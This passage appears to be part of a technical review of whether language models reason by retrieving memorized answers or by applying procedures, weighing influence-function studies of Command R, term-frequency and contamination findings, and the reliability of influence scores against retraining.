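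Social and scientific reasoning depended on different parts of the corpus, and the contrast was sharper for the reasoning tests than for the knowledge tests. When the researchers made the model unlearn an influential topic, such as literature for social reasoning, its performance on the matching test fell more than in random comparisons. This agrees with the finding from Command R that different kinds of reasoning draw on different documents. But classifying documents by topic can't separate those that demonstrate a method from those that contain the answer, so the project doesn't settle whether models reason from procedures or from memorized answers.

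Chang et al., in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, traced the outputs of a model with 8 billion parameters and found that the documents that state a fact are often not the ones that most influence the model's answer. Many influential documents did contain the fact, but others supported the answer indirectly, for instance by exposing the model to certain names or types of relation. Answers can therefore be missing from the top of a ranking even when the model is recalling a fact, so their absence for reasoning questions is weaker evidence that the model is not recalling answers. However, the influential documents and the documents that state the fact overlapped more as models grew and trained on more text.

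Sindlinger and colleagues borrowed the idea of sampling 5 million items for a controlled test on GPT-2-style models. They trained each model with and without the sentences that carried a particular fact or grammatical pattern, so they knew which sentences should be influential. The sentences with the highest scores were relevant on average, but did not always contain the fact or pattern. The researchers criticize earlier work, including the Command R study, for not clearly isolating the property that is supposed to matter. For example, a page with the slope formula also shares words such as "slope" and "points" with the question, and we can't tell from the score alone which of these made the page influential. Their own test did not cover mathematical reasoning.

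*OLMoTrace (2025)* presents a simpler method, a tool that searches the training data of Ai2's models for passages that match their output word for word. In one example, a model correctly solved a combinatorics problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students, and the tool found some of the arithmetic verbatim in the training data. The model could have remembered those steps, but text matching can't establish that it did. Ruis and colleagues also found the answers to many steps in their sample, in documents that had little influence on what the model wrote.

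## The case that reasoning is retrieval

Laura Ruis expected to confirm that a model that seems to reason is retrieving stored answers, a view that she and her colleagues say is prevalent among researchers. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Subbarao Kambhampati (2024) argues for a related view that he calls approximate retrieval. Kambhampati is a computer scientist at Arizona State University whose group tests language models on planning problems, in which a program must find a series of actions that leads to a goal.

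Unlike a database, which returns an exact copy of a stored record, a language model rebuilds text word by word from probabilities it learned in training, mixing material from many sources. Kambhampati thinks this explains why models can write something new, why they make things up, and why they "can't even guarantee memorizing complete answers". He sees nothing in how developers train and use these models to suggest that the models could do principled reasoning, which often requires a long search for a solution.

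He also calls them "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, and the simplest kind does so by counting how often each word followed those words in its training text. By his reckoning, the GPT-3.5 model behind the original ChatGPT was roughly a 3,001-gram model. That describes the model's inputs and outputs, but counting can't explain how it gets from one to the other, because almost every stretch of 3,000 tokens is new and has no count to look up. The model must have condensed its training text into something that can handle new sequences, and the dispute is about what that something is.

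Kambhampati's own evidence comes from Blocks World, a classic planning test in which a program has to work out how to rearrange stacks of blocks. In 2023, GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30% of the problems. When his group renamed the objects and actions without changing the logic, GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply, but ordinary planning software was unaffected. This suggests that GPT-4 depended on familiar descriptions of the problem. The larger Command R model had a milder form of the same weakness, since it solved linear equations reliably only when the unknown was called x.

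GPT-4 is now an old model, and Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept in *Position* that newer reasoning models seem to do significantly better on planning. These models, including early ones such as DeepSeek's R1, write out long sequences of steps before they answer. The group still finds them brittle when the wording of a prompt changes.

Kambhampati counts a shortcut as reasoning only if one can establish from first principles that it is correct, though he doesn't dismiss spotting patterns. He also admits that it's hard to tell memorizing from solving, in people as well as in machines. His example is the interview question about why manhole covers are round. It may have tested analytical skill the first time an interviewer asked it, but now it mostly tests whether the candidate has practiced interview questions.

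### Three things a model might retrieve

"Retrieval" can mean at least three different things, which the sum (7 − 4) × 7 illustrates.

In whole-answer recall, the model has seen this sum, or a reworded version of the same problem, and reproduces the answer, 21. This could explain success on a leaked test question, but it is a poor general account of reasoning. Kambhampati does not defend this account because he doubts that models can reliably memorize complete answers.

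In step recall, the model has stored 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21 separately and combines them. Ruis and colleagues set out to test this hypothesis. Step recall requires much less memory than storing every full answer. With numbers from 0 to 20, there are 9,261 problems of the form (a − b) × c, but only 441 subtractions and 441 multiplications of two such numbers. Fewer than 900 stored results would therefore cover every problem in which a − b isn't negative. But the model would also have to pick the right results and use them in the right order. Kambhampati makes a similar distinction in planning between knowing what actions are available and assembling them into a plan that works.

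The third possibility is that the model retrieves procedures. From many sums with brackets, it has formed something like a template (work out the bracket, then multiply), and it recalls this template and fills in the new numbers. According to the compiled-from-examples reply, this is still retrieval, because a procedure distilled from many training examples is a stored pattern. Its supporters can add that most procedures rest on recall at some level. A pupil who multiplies 23 by 18 on paper follows a method, but part of it is remembering that 3 × 8 is 24. If they are right, evidence that models use procedures doesn't refute retrieval, and only changes our idea of what the models retrieve.

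### What Kambhampati says is compiled

Kambhampati uses the word "compile" for a shift from System 2 to System 1, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking. Compiling a program means translating it in advance into a form that a computer can run quickly. When developers improve a model's planning by fine-tuning it on planning problems and their solutions, they are, in his view, only "converting the planning task into a memory-based approximate retrieval". The model stores solutions that something else found through slower work.

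Kambhampati and colleagues describe a more elaborate form of compiling for reasoning models. Developers give a model many artificial problems, and the model writes out steps and an answer for each. An external program, called a verifier, checks the answers. Further training then makes the sequences that ended in correct answers more likely. The group describes this as "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters". The parameters therefore take in information about which attempts succeeded.

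This happens after pretraining, so the Command R study did not measure it. But the verifier can only select among attempts that the model can already produce, and Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that this ability may come from worked derivations in the pretraining data. The compiled-from-examples reply goes further and treats pretraining itself as a kind of compiling of formulas, programs and worked examples. This claim naturally extends what Kambhampati has written about fine-tuning and verifiers, but it is a separate claim.

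Kambhampati and colleagues also doubt that a model's written steps show how it reached its answer. They examined models that other researchers had trained to imitate the step-by-step records of search algorithms. A significant fraction of the models' steps broke the algorithm's rules, yet some of the invalid sequences ended in the right answer. The smaller Command R model likewise made two mistakes in a slope calculation that canceled out.

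### Accuracy and the frequency of numbers

If a model recalls the results of steps, it should do better on steps that occur often in its training text. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested this on three models from the research group EleutherAI, the largest being the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J-6B. This was possible because the models' training corpus, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public.

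The researchers counted how often each number occurs in the Pile and then asked the models questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" The first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50, which gave 5,000 questions each for multiplication and addition. Each prompt contained up to 16 solved examples, and the model had to answer directly, without writing out steps. The researchers then subtracted its accuracy on the least frequent tenth of the cases from its accuracy on the most frequent tenth. They did this for three kinds of frequency. These are the results for GPT-J-6B with two solved examples in the prompt:

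| | Multiplication | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 35.9% | 88.2% |
| Gap by frequency of the first number | 77.6 points | 16.8 points |
| Gap by frequency of both numbers close together | 79.3 points | 21.7 points |
| Gap by frequency of the first number close to the answer | 89.9 points | 21.9 points |

A gap of 89.9 points, out of a possible 100, means the model got at least 89.9% of the most frequent cases right and at most 10.1% of the least frequent. The frequency measure behind this gap is also the closest to step recall, because it counts how often a number occurs within a few words of the correct product.

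Even the rarer numbers in the test occur millions of times in the Pile, so the model had many chances to learn them. Yet its accuracy differed by more than 20 points between multiplying by 24 and multiplying by 23, which are about equally hard to do by hand.

Razeghi and colleagues used these results to challenge an earlier argument by GPT-3's developers, who had found few exact phrases such as "NUM1 plus NUM2" in the model's training data and took this as a sign that it wasn't answering arithmetic questions from memory. But if accuracy depends on how common a single number is, a search for exact phrases can't rule out that the training text influences the answers.

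Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and they accept that other factors may explain part of the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers. One likely factor is that common numbers are often small or round. Multiplying by 10 or 20 is easier than multiplying by 17 or 83, so a model that multiplies by an unreliable method would also do better on common numbers.

One result from Razeghi and colleagues' tests on units of time fits step recall badly. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and with 16 solved examples, GPT-J-6B got every such question right, whether the numbers were common or rare. Converting years to months requires multiplying by 12, and there it got only 56.7% right, with a gap of 58.7 points between common and rare numbers. The model seems to have learned to add a zero to any number, but had no equally reliable rule for multiplying by 12. The researchers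 find this explanation plausible, but say they may have counted the wrong frequencies for decades.

These results come from models that are poor at arithmetic. GPT-J-6B never averaged more than 43% on multiplication, and it answered without writing out its steps, whereas the Command R models wrote out theirs and solved most of their problems. The study shows that a model can fail in the way that step recall predicts, but it can't show that a model that mostly succeeds is recalling steps.

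### From numbers to phrases

*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) compared reasoning with other tasks. The researchers paired phrases in a question with related phrases in its correct answer, and counted how often the two occur in the same training document. A model that depends on such associations should give higher probabilities to answers whose phrases often occur alongside those of the question. The researchers measured memorization by the rank correlation between the counts and the probabilities, which compares only their order and is 1 when the order is the same.

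Their main models were the Pythia family, with up to 12 billion parameters, which EleutherAI also trained on the Pile. For trivia questions, the correlation was above 0.35 at the best phrase length, and it rose with model size. For GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school word problems, they found no significant correlation with either Pythia or two early Olmo models. Within MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, memorization measured with three-word phrases was stronger for knowledge questions than for questions that need calculation or logic, but the difference largely disappeared with five-word phrases.

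This contrast between facts and reasoning resembles the one in the Command R study and counts against retrieval, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Wang and colleagues define generalization as the opposite of memorization, so even random output would count as generalizing by their measure. The Pythia models also solved under 5% of the GSM8K problems in the main experiments, and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model solved only about 3%. With so few correct solutions, we can't learn much from the missing correlation about how a capable model finds one.

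They also estimated influence directly, without the Hessian, by multiplying the gradients of documents and test questions at several stages of training. Relevant documents had the most influence on trivia, less on MMLU and the least on translation. But they used only 50 documents per question and left GSM8K out of this comparison.

### Tracing single tokens

Later models made it possible to study solutions that are mostly correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, used a 13-billion-parameter model from Ai2's OLMo 2 series, which solved 82.0% of GSM8K. For a given token in a solution, they took the model's 20 most likely candidates and compared their probabilities with how often each appears in similar contexts in the training corpus. They made separate comparisons for the words just before the token, important words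 in the question, and important words earlier in the solution. They treat the rank correlation from each comparison as a memorization score.

In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appears in a list of nine items. The correct answer is six. The model went through the list item by item, described a tenth item that doesn't exist, and concluded that "pitanga" appears five times. The score for the words just before "5" was 0.81, compared with 0.03 for the words in the question. "Appearing 5" is a common sequence in the training text, and the model seems to have continued the phrase instead of counting.

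Li and colleagues report that such local memorization was behind up to 67% of wrong tokens. Their method assigns every wrong token to whichever of the three sources has the highest score, even if all three scores are low. So the figure means that for 67% of the wrong tokens in GSM8K solutions, the words just before the token had the strongest association with it, which doesn't show that memorization caused 67% of the errors.

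The scores also help locate errors, which is a better sign that frequent phrases contribute to them. Within a faulty step in a GSM8K solution, the token with the highest memorization score was wrong 45.5% of the time, while a randomly chosen token would have been wrong 15.8% of the time. This is still a correlation, and Li and colleagues did not change the training data to see if the errors went away.

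The scores are harder to interpret when a step is correct. After "3 × 7 =", the most common continuation in the training text is presumably 21, which is also what the model would get by calculating. A high score is therefore consistent with both retrieval and calculation.

The researchers also made the numbers in the GSM8K problems less familiar by changing them to larger numbers (15 might become 178), decimals, or binary numbers. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of heavy reliance on memorization, but the changes also make the calculations harder, and even a person who understood the problems perfectly would make more mistakes in binary.

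Their comparison of correct and incorrect steps avoids part of this difficulty. Memorization scores were higher for correct steps than for incorrect ones on the original problems, but higher for incorrect steps on the altered problems. One would expect this if the model falls back on common continuations when its predictions are uncertain, since these are usually right for familiar numbers and usually wrong for unfamiliar ones. A model could do this and still use a general procedure to set out the problem.

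### Reworded test questions

Benchmark contamination is the most direct evidence that models benefit from having seen the answers. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that semantic duplicates of test questions (the same content in different words) were widespread in the training data of Ai2's Olmo 3 models, even though Ai2 had tried hard to filter out duplicates.

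The researchers measured the effect by fine-tuning models on such duplicates. Accuracy on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, rose by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on a comparison benchmark stayed the same. When the fine-tuning data contained a realistic number of duplicates, the models also improved on held-out questions from the same benchmark.

Whole-answer recall can't explain an improvement on held-back questions. The models must have learned something about how questions of that type work, though for MuSR it was too narrow to help on the comparison benchmark. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* calls this pattern shallow generalization. It fits the idea of procedures compiled from examples and resembles the lack of transfer between slopes and linear equations in Command R. Improvements on one programming benchmark, MBPP, did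 carry over to another, HumanEval, so the learning was not always so narrow. None of these are mathematics benchmarks, so the effect on mathematical problems could be larger or smaller.

### What each version predicts

Whole-answer recall and step recall both predict that documents containing the answers will rank high for reasoning queries. In the Command R study they almost never did, although the sample contained some of these documents. For more than half of the 20 arithmetic queries, Ruis and colleagues found the answer to at least one step in documents ranked outside the top 500. One document containing 5 + 4 = 9, for example, ranked 2,140th. They found only three such answers for slopes and linear equations combined, so the evidence against step recall is weaker for those tasks.

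If the model recalls steps, two queries that share a step should also share influential documents. Yet Ruis and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 for two slope queries with the same layout and no step in common, and only 0.55 for another pair with an identical step but different layouts. A times table could help with many different calculations, but it would contain answers, so the search would have counted it.

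Answers to very common steps might rank low even if the model recalls them, but that can't explain why pages with the slope formula rank high across many queries. To explain those rankings, a supporter of step recall has to assume that the model also stores a procedure for determining which steps to recall.

All of these findings are compatible with the reply that models compile their procedures from examples. If a model has distilled a procedure from many documents, formulas and worked examples should rank high for every problem of the same kind. The view that models genuinely reason from procedural knowledge predicts the same rankings, so influence scores can't distinguish the two views.

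Removing procedural documents from the training data would be a stronger test of the two kinds of answer retrieval, but it would require retraining the model.

| Measurement | Whole answers recalled | Step results recalled and joined | Procedures compiled from examples | Command R findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do documents with answers rank high? | Yes, those with the final answer | Yes, those with the result of a step, unless the step is very common | No, formulas and worked examples do | Rarely: 2 of 40 reasoning queries for the smaller model, none for the larger |
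| Do the same documents serve many queries? | No, except for near-identical questions | Only queries with a step in common | Yes, all queries of the same kind | Yes for arithmetic and slopes, hardly for linear equations |
| How concentrated is influence? | On a few documents | On a few documents for each step, unless the step is very common | Spread over many documents | Mostly lower and steadier than for facts, but the larger model's top documents have a slightly larger share |
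| What happens if procedural documents are removed? | Little change while the answers remain | The model keeps the step results but may choose or order them wrongly | Accuracy falls on every problem of that kind | No result |

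## Do influence scores show what a document contributed?

The comparison between facts and sums is reliable only if the influence scores are. Nobody has checked the Command R scores against retraining, because every check would require another pretraining run. Researchers have checked influence scores on smaller networks and on fine-tuning, with mixed results, and some have concluded that the scores measure something different from what people usually want to know.

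### The mismatch with retraining

Grosse and colleagues report that a 2021 paper by Basu and colleagues, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that influence functions for neural networks poorly match the effect of retraining. They cite three more papers, from 2022 and 2023, that also found the estimates inaccurate for modern networks.

The classical derivation makes two assumptions that don't hold for large networks. The first is that a single setting of the parameters fits the data best. A large network has many settings that fit equally well, and retraining without a document could end at any of them, so the difference between the old and new parameters may have little to do with the missing document. The second is that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which it usually hasn't.

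Stopping training early can make the formula's prediction differ greatly from the result of retraining, as the one-parameter example with the data 1, 2 and 3 shows. With a thousand copies of each number, the best θ is 2, but suppose training stopped at 1.5. If we add a single 5 with a weight of 1/3000, the formula predicts that θ will rise by 0.0012. Retraining all the way to the minimum with the 5 included moves θ from 1.5 to 2.001, a rise of 0.501. The prediction is too small by a factor of more than 400, but the 5 contributes only about 0.001 of the rise, and the rest comes from finishing the original training.

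Retraining is also an unstable standard. Sindlinger and colleagues cite recent work showing that the effect of leaving out one training example depends heavily on randomness in training. Two pretraining runs that use the same documents in a different order would probably differ more than two runs whose data differ by a single document. If so, there is no single answer to what the model would have written without that document.

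### The question the scores do answer

Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 with *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* They split the error into five parts and found that three of them, all caused by the two failed assumptions, accounted for most of it. They then found a counterfactual that the formula does approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

The PBRF starts from the trained model as it is. It gives one document a little extra weight and lets the parameters adjust to fit that document better, with a penalty on two kinds of change: changes in the model's predictions on its training data, and changes in the parameters themselves. For each weight ε, the PBRF gives the parameters that strike the best balance:

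$$\theta^{s}(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(h(\theta,x_i),\,h(\theta^s,x_i)\big) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here θˢ is the final parameters of the trained model, whether or not training reached a minimum, and h(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output for the i-th training input. The middle term is the loss on the document z. The last term penalizes moving the parameters away from their trained values, and the damping constant λ sets the strength of that penalty. Damping is therefore part of the PBRF's definition, not just the numerical fix it first appeared to be.

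D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far a new output ŷ has moved from the old output ŷˢ:

$$D_i(\hat y,\hat y^s) = L_i(\hat y) - L_i(\hat y^s) - \nabla L_i(\hat y^s)^\top(\hat y-\hat y^s)$$

This term is the loss at the new output minus a linear approximation of that loss made at the old output. Subtracting the approximation removes any reward for continuing the original training. For a squared-error loss, the term equals half the squared distance between the two outputs. For a language model, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities, which measures how much the two distributions differ. The correct answers cancel out in both cases, so the term penalizes changes from the old predictions whether they were right or wrong.

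In the example where training stopped at θ = 1.5, the PBRF without damping gives θ = 1.5012, the rise of 0.0012 that the formula predicted.

For small weights, the change in the parameters is proportional to −(G + λI)⁻¹∇L, where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. EK-FAC approximates this expression. Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the PBRF and found it about as accurate as the much slower iterative method. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the PBRF captures what happens in training.

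An influence score estimates how the probability of a completion would change if we adjusted a finished model to fit one document slightly better while keeping its other predictions nearly the same. This is a reasonable way to find documents relevant to a completion, but a much weaker guide to how the model would have turned out if it had been trained without them.

### What a local estimate could miss

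Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss "the formation of complex circuits" during training. A circuit is a group of parameters that together carry out an operation, such as one found in transformers that copies text from earlier in the input. Influence functions could also miss when a model reorganizes its internal representations as a whole.

This limitation matters more for reasoning than for facts. A model can plausibly learn the height of Everest gradually, with each page that mentions it making the answer slightly more likely, and one more page at the end of training would have much the same effect as the earlier ones. Subtraction may instead depend on a circuit whose parts are of little use until all of them are in place, and the documents that led the model to develop those parts may have had their effect early in training. By the end of training, the model predicts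 such documents well, so their gradients are small and their scores low. The PBRF also can't represent a model in which the circuit never formed, because it stays close to a model in which the circuit exists.

This limitation doesn't clearly favor either side of the dispute. Worksheets that taught a model to subtract might be missing from the top of the rankings, but so might pages from which it memorized that 7 − 4 = 3, if it did so early in training. The limitation is still another reason to doubt that the pages with the slope formula explain how the models do the arithmetic.

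Redundancy causes a related problem. If ten thousand pages teach the same rule, removing one makes almost no difference, but removing all of them could make far more than ten thousand times that difference. Sindlinger and colleagues cite research on this weakness of leave-one-out estimates, which tend to miss the effects of groups. The weakness matters here because a model learns a widely taught procedure from a large group of documents.

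### The approximations in the Command R study

The Command R scores only estimate the PBRF, and Ruis and colleagues list the approximations involved:

| Approximation | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| First-order estimate | The effect grows in proportion to the document's weight |
| Multilayer perceptron parameters only | Influence through the attention mechanism can be ignored |
| Independent layers | Curvature that links parameters in different layers can be set to zero |
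| Independent signals and gradients | Within a layer, the input signals are unrelated to the gradients at the outputs |
| Sampled curvature | 100,000 documents represent the whole corpus |
| Split eigenvector matrices | Each matrix can be cut into two pieces (7B) or four (35B) |
| Low-rank query gradients | A few patterns reproduce each query's gradient |
| Identity for the fine-tuning stage | Fine-tuning needs no curvature correction of its own |

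The comparison on a 124-million-parameter model suggests that splitting the matrices and compressing the gradients do little harm, but it can't test the other assumptions.

Ruis and colleagues restricted their influence calculations to multilayer perceptron parameters because EK-FAC is not properly defined for attention layers, although they did include the ordinary dense layers inside the attention layers.

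The assumption about fine-tuning is needed because the query gradients come from the fine-tuned models and everything else comes from the base models. A fuller calculation would adjust each query gradient for the curvature of the fine-tuning stage before comparing it with the documents. Setting that curvature to the identity skips the adjustment, and this shortcut is safest if fine-tuning changed the models only slightly.

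Ruis and colleagues cite earlier papers that justify these approximations. They also say their own retraining experiments should ease "some of these concerns, but not all".

### Removing examples and training again

The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on a dataset and used influence functions to find the examples that most helped it with 50 validation items. They removed those examples, fine-tuned the original model again, and measured its performance on the same 50 items. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of examples chosen at random or by TracIn, a method based on the similarity between the gradients of a training example and a query. TracIn can combine several snapshots of a model from training, but here they used only the final one and did not correct for curvature. For each choice of examples, they fine-tuned the model five times with the data in different orders.

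The first experiment used GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, and WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. Performance was measured by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so a higher value means worse predictions. The other two used a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere's earlier Command 2 series. DROP asks questions about a passage that can require adding, subtracting or counting, and the model writes its own answer. RACE is a multiple-choice reading test. These are the averages after the largest removals:

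| Test | Examples removed | Influence functions | TracIn | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2, perplexity | 300 | 23.05 | 22.45 | 22.15 |
| DROP, accuracy | 2,000 of 8,000 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| RACE, accuracy | 2,500 of 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The clearest result is for WikiText-2, where removing 50 examples chosen by influence functions raised perplexity to 22.49, slightly more than removing 300 chosen by TracIn. Perplexity was only about 4% higher than after random removal, but the effect barely varied between runs. Removing the 300 examples scored as most harmful had the opposite effect, giving a perplexity of 23.32, compared with 24.85 after random removal in the same experiment.

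DROP is more relevant to reasoning. Accuracy was 0.57 after the researchers removed a random quarter of the fine-tuning data, and 0.38 after they removed the quarter that influence functions ranked highest. With 50 questions, that is a difference of nine or ten correct answers. The advantage of influence functions over TracIn is much less certain. It is two or three questions, about as much as the results varied between runs, and TracIn did slightly better when the researchers removed 1,000 examples.

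The gaps were smaller on RACE, and the results varied considerably, which Ruis and colleagues attribute to overfitting in some runs. They suggest that curvature made less difference in the two accuracy tests because they trained those models for only one pass through the data, compared with three for WikiText-2, and curvature matters more over longer training.

These experiments test whether influence scores, which concern probabilities, also predict whether a language model's answers are correct. Ruis and colleagues knew of no earlier evidence that they do. But all three experiments removed fine-tuning data, and none retrained a model on altered pretraining data. The researchers could score every fine-tuning example, and each one was a noticeable share of the total, unlike a pretraining document. Ruis and colleagues would like to see a similar experiment on part of a 7-billion-parameter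 model's pretraining data, but they call it "incredibly computationally expensive".

The experiments also removed examples only from the two ends of the rankings, so they can show that highly ranked examples matter, but not that examples in the middle don't. The case against answer retrieval depends on the middle, because many documents with answers to arithmetic steps ranked there. Testing it would require removing those documents and checking whether the model still gets the sums right.

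### A lunar eclipse at the top of the ranking

Some of the rankings contain obvious oddities. One query asks for the slope of the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92). The most influential document for the larger model's completion was a web page about the total lunar eclipse of December 8, 1946, as seen from Rawaki, an island in Kiribati. The page lists when the eclipse began, peaked and ended. It has nothing to do with slopes and shares few word sequences with the query.

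No other query had an unrelated document in first place. But Ruis and colleagues saw seemingly irrelevant documents elsewhere in the larger model's rankings, which they did not notice with the smaller model. Nobody knows whether such documents are noise or affect the completion in a way that a reader can't see.

Ruis and colleagues argue that noise can't easily explain the contrast between factual and slope questions, because it should affect both equally. But individual documents had less influence on reasoning queries than on most factual ones, so the same amount of noise would hide more of that influence. It might hide a faint effect from a page containing 19 − 62 = −43, although it evidently didn't hide the pages with the slope formula.

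The two Command R models' influence scores also had an average correlation of only 0.02 across the 36 prompts that both models answered. The highest correlation was 0.19, for the capital of Belgium, even though both models gave exactly the same answer to that question. These low correlations are surprising because the models learned from the same data. Ruis and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the larger model relies on very different documents from those the smaller one relies on, but unreliable scores could also produce a correlation near zero.

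The formula pages are evidence that the scores are not just noise. Of the 20 pages that Ruis and colleagues identified, 18 appeared in the smaller model's top 100 lists and 8 in the larger model's, so 6 must have appeared in both. That much overlap would be very unlikely if the rankings of 5 million documents were mostly random.

### A controlled test in pretraining

Sindlinger and colleagues repeatedly pretrained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that carried a given fact or grammatical pattern, a test that the fine-tuning experiments could not provide. This was feasible because the models were small. The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

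One of the grammatical patterns was reflexive pronouns, where a model that has learned the pattern should prefer "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". With the larger amounts of text, filtering lowered accuracy to about chance for three of the four patterns. The researchers then ranked sentences by how much more each supported the correct version than the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten contained the pattern.

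For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern, compared with at most 51% for two other patterns and 30% for reflexive pronouns. Many of the remaining sentences were still loosely relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine forms.

Facts were harder to trace. For a model trained on general text, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. For a model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 26%. In a closer look at the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one part.

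The filtering results fit poorly with the idea that models store facts as sentences. The models trained without the supporting sentences lost 52 facts in the general collection and 261 in Wikipedia. Based on the accuracies that Sindlinger and colleagues report, the full models had learned roughly 110 and 660 of these facts, so the filtered models kept more than half. The filters may have missed some sentences, and the test offered a fixed list of possible answers, which makes guessing easier. Still, it seems that a model can sometimes answer correctly without having read a sentence that states the answer. Factual questions may therefore be a less pure example of retrieval than the Command R comparison assumes.

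Their method was close to the one in the Command R study, but it used the uncorrected version of the curvature approximation (K-FAC) and applied it to compressed gradients. They left out the eigenvalue correction because it brought no clear improvement in their trials. Their method was the most consistent of the three they compared, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest.

The design used by Sindlinger and colleagues also requires a property that a model learns from particular examples. They acknowledge that it can't fully isolate one that emerges from many examples in combination. A general procedure for subtraction, the kind of property that matters most for reasoning, would probably emerge that way, so filtering out a set of sentences might not remove it.

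### When removal has little effect

Other recent tests are less favorable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies including *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2025) as evidence that removing or upweighting the examples that influence functions select often works little better than doing the same to random examples.

Luo and colleagues asked whether the scores pick the wrong examples or whether changing an example's weight is a weak way to use them. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied abstention, the tendency to decline a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC and 300 sample questions to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention. One example ranked as helpful is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a response explaining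 that a fictional character doesn't have one.

They then took 2.5% of the data from one end of the ranking and either deleted those examples or doubled their weight. If the scores were accurate, deleting helpful examples should make a model abstain less, and doubling their weight should make it abstain more. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the wrong direction. They also tried other weights and found no steady relation between the size of the change and its effect.

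Rewriting the responses worked much better than deleting the examples. The researchers kept the selected questions but replaced the responses. The models abstained more when the new responses declined to answer, and less when the new responses encouraged answering. Both effects were considerably larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples. So the examples selected by influence score were closely connected with the behavior, even though the scores failed to predict the effect of deleting them.

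This seems to conflict with the DROP experiment, where deletion had a large effect, but differences between the two tests could explain why. Ruis and colleagues removed up to a quarter of the data, ten times the share that Luo and colleagues changed. They also measured accuracy on the same 50 questions they had used to choose the examples, whereas Luo and colleagues evaluated on separate questions. Changing accuracy on 50 particular questions by deleting the examples that matter for them is easier than changing a general tendency. Reasoning from a procedure is also a general tendency, so Luo and colleagues' harder test may be more relevant.

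Some newer methods, such as MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), try to approximate real retraining more closely by following a document's effect through the steps of training, instead of estimating it from the finished model. In principle, they could detect documents that mattered early in training but have small gradients at the end. Sindlinger and colleagues left them out because these methods don't scale well to many queries. The Command R study needed 100 queries for each model, so it would have faced the same obstacle.

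### What applies to the Command R rankings

The criticism by Basu and colleagues and the reply by Bae and colleagues both apply to EK-FAC on pretraining data, because EK-FAC estimates the PBRF regardless of which data it scores. A high score for a page with the slope formula is not evidence that the model would have failed to learn slopes without that page.

The benefit of correcting for curvature probably carries over to pretraining as well. It appeared in the WikiText-2 experiment and in the pretraining experiments of Sindlinger and colleagues, which used a related approximation. If Ruis and colleagues are right that curvature matters more over longer training, the benefit could be greater in pretraining than in their own tests. We can't infer much about pretraining from the size of the effects in the fine-tuning tests, because a single document has much less weight in a pretraining corpus.

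The general pattern in the controlled pretraining test is safer to apply to Command R than the percentages are. Command R's top-ranked documents are likely to be a mixture of direct and indirect evidence. Its rankings may be even less precise than those in the test, because Ruis and colleagues scored only the completion that the model wrote, while Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the contrast between a right and a wrong answer. In the test, scoring the right answer alone was not enough for two of the four grammatical patterns, including reflexive pronouns. Sindlinger and colleagues also found that dividing scores by gradient size favored very short sentences such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Ruis and colleagues made a similar adjustment before reading documents, but this flaw is unlikely to affect their rankings because their documents were all 512 tokens long.

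The negative results on deletion make it risky to assume that removing procedural pages from pretraining would have the effect the scores predict. But those results come from fine-tuning and from one main behavior, so they don't establish that removing the pages would have no effect.

The tests give some support to the Command R argument's claim that pages with formulas and code are relevant to the models' solutions, since highly ranked documents are usually connected with the behavior being studied. They give much less support to its other claim, that pages with the answers are unimportant, which no retraining experiment has examined. The contrast with factual questions makes general inaccuracy less of a threat to that claim, but it doesn't rule out errors that mainly affect calculation. The scores leave out most of the attention mechanism and miss circuits that formed early in training,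 and either limitation could cause such errors.

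## Do the patterns reflect the procedure or the format?

In the Command R study, a document's influence on one slope question partly predicts its influence on another, which suggests that the models learned a common method. But the slope questions also share wording and layout, so a document could help with many of them just by making the model more likely to write "Substituting the values into the formula, we have:" and start a new line.

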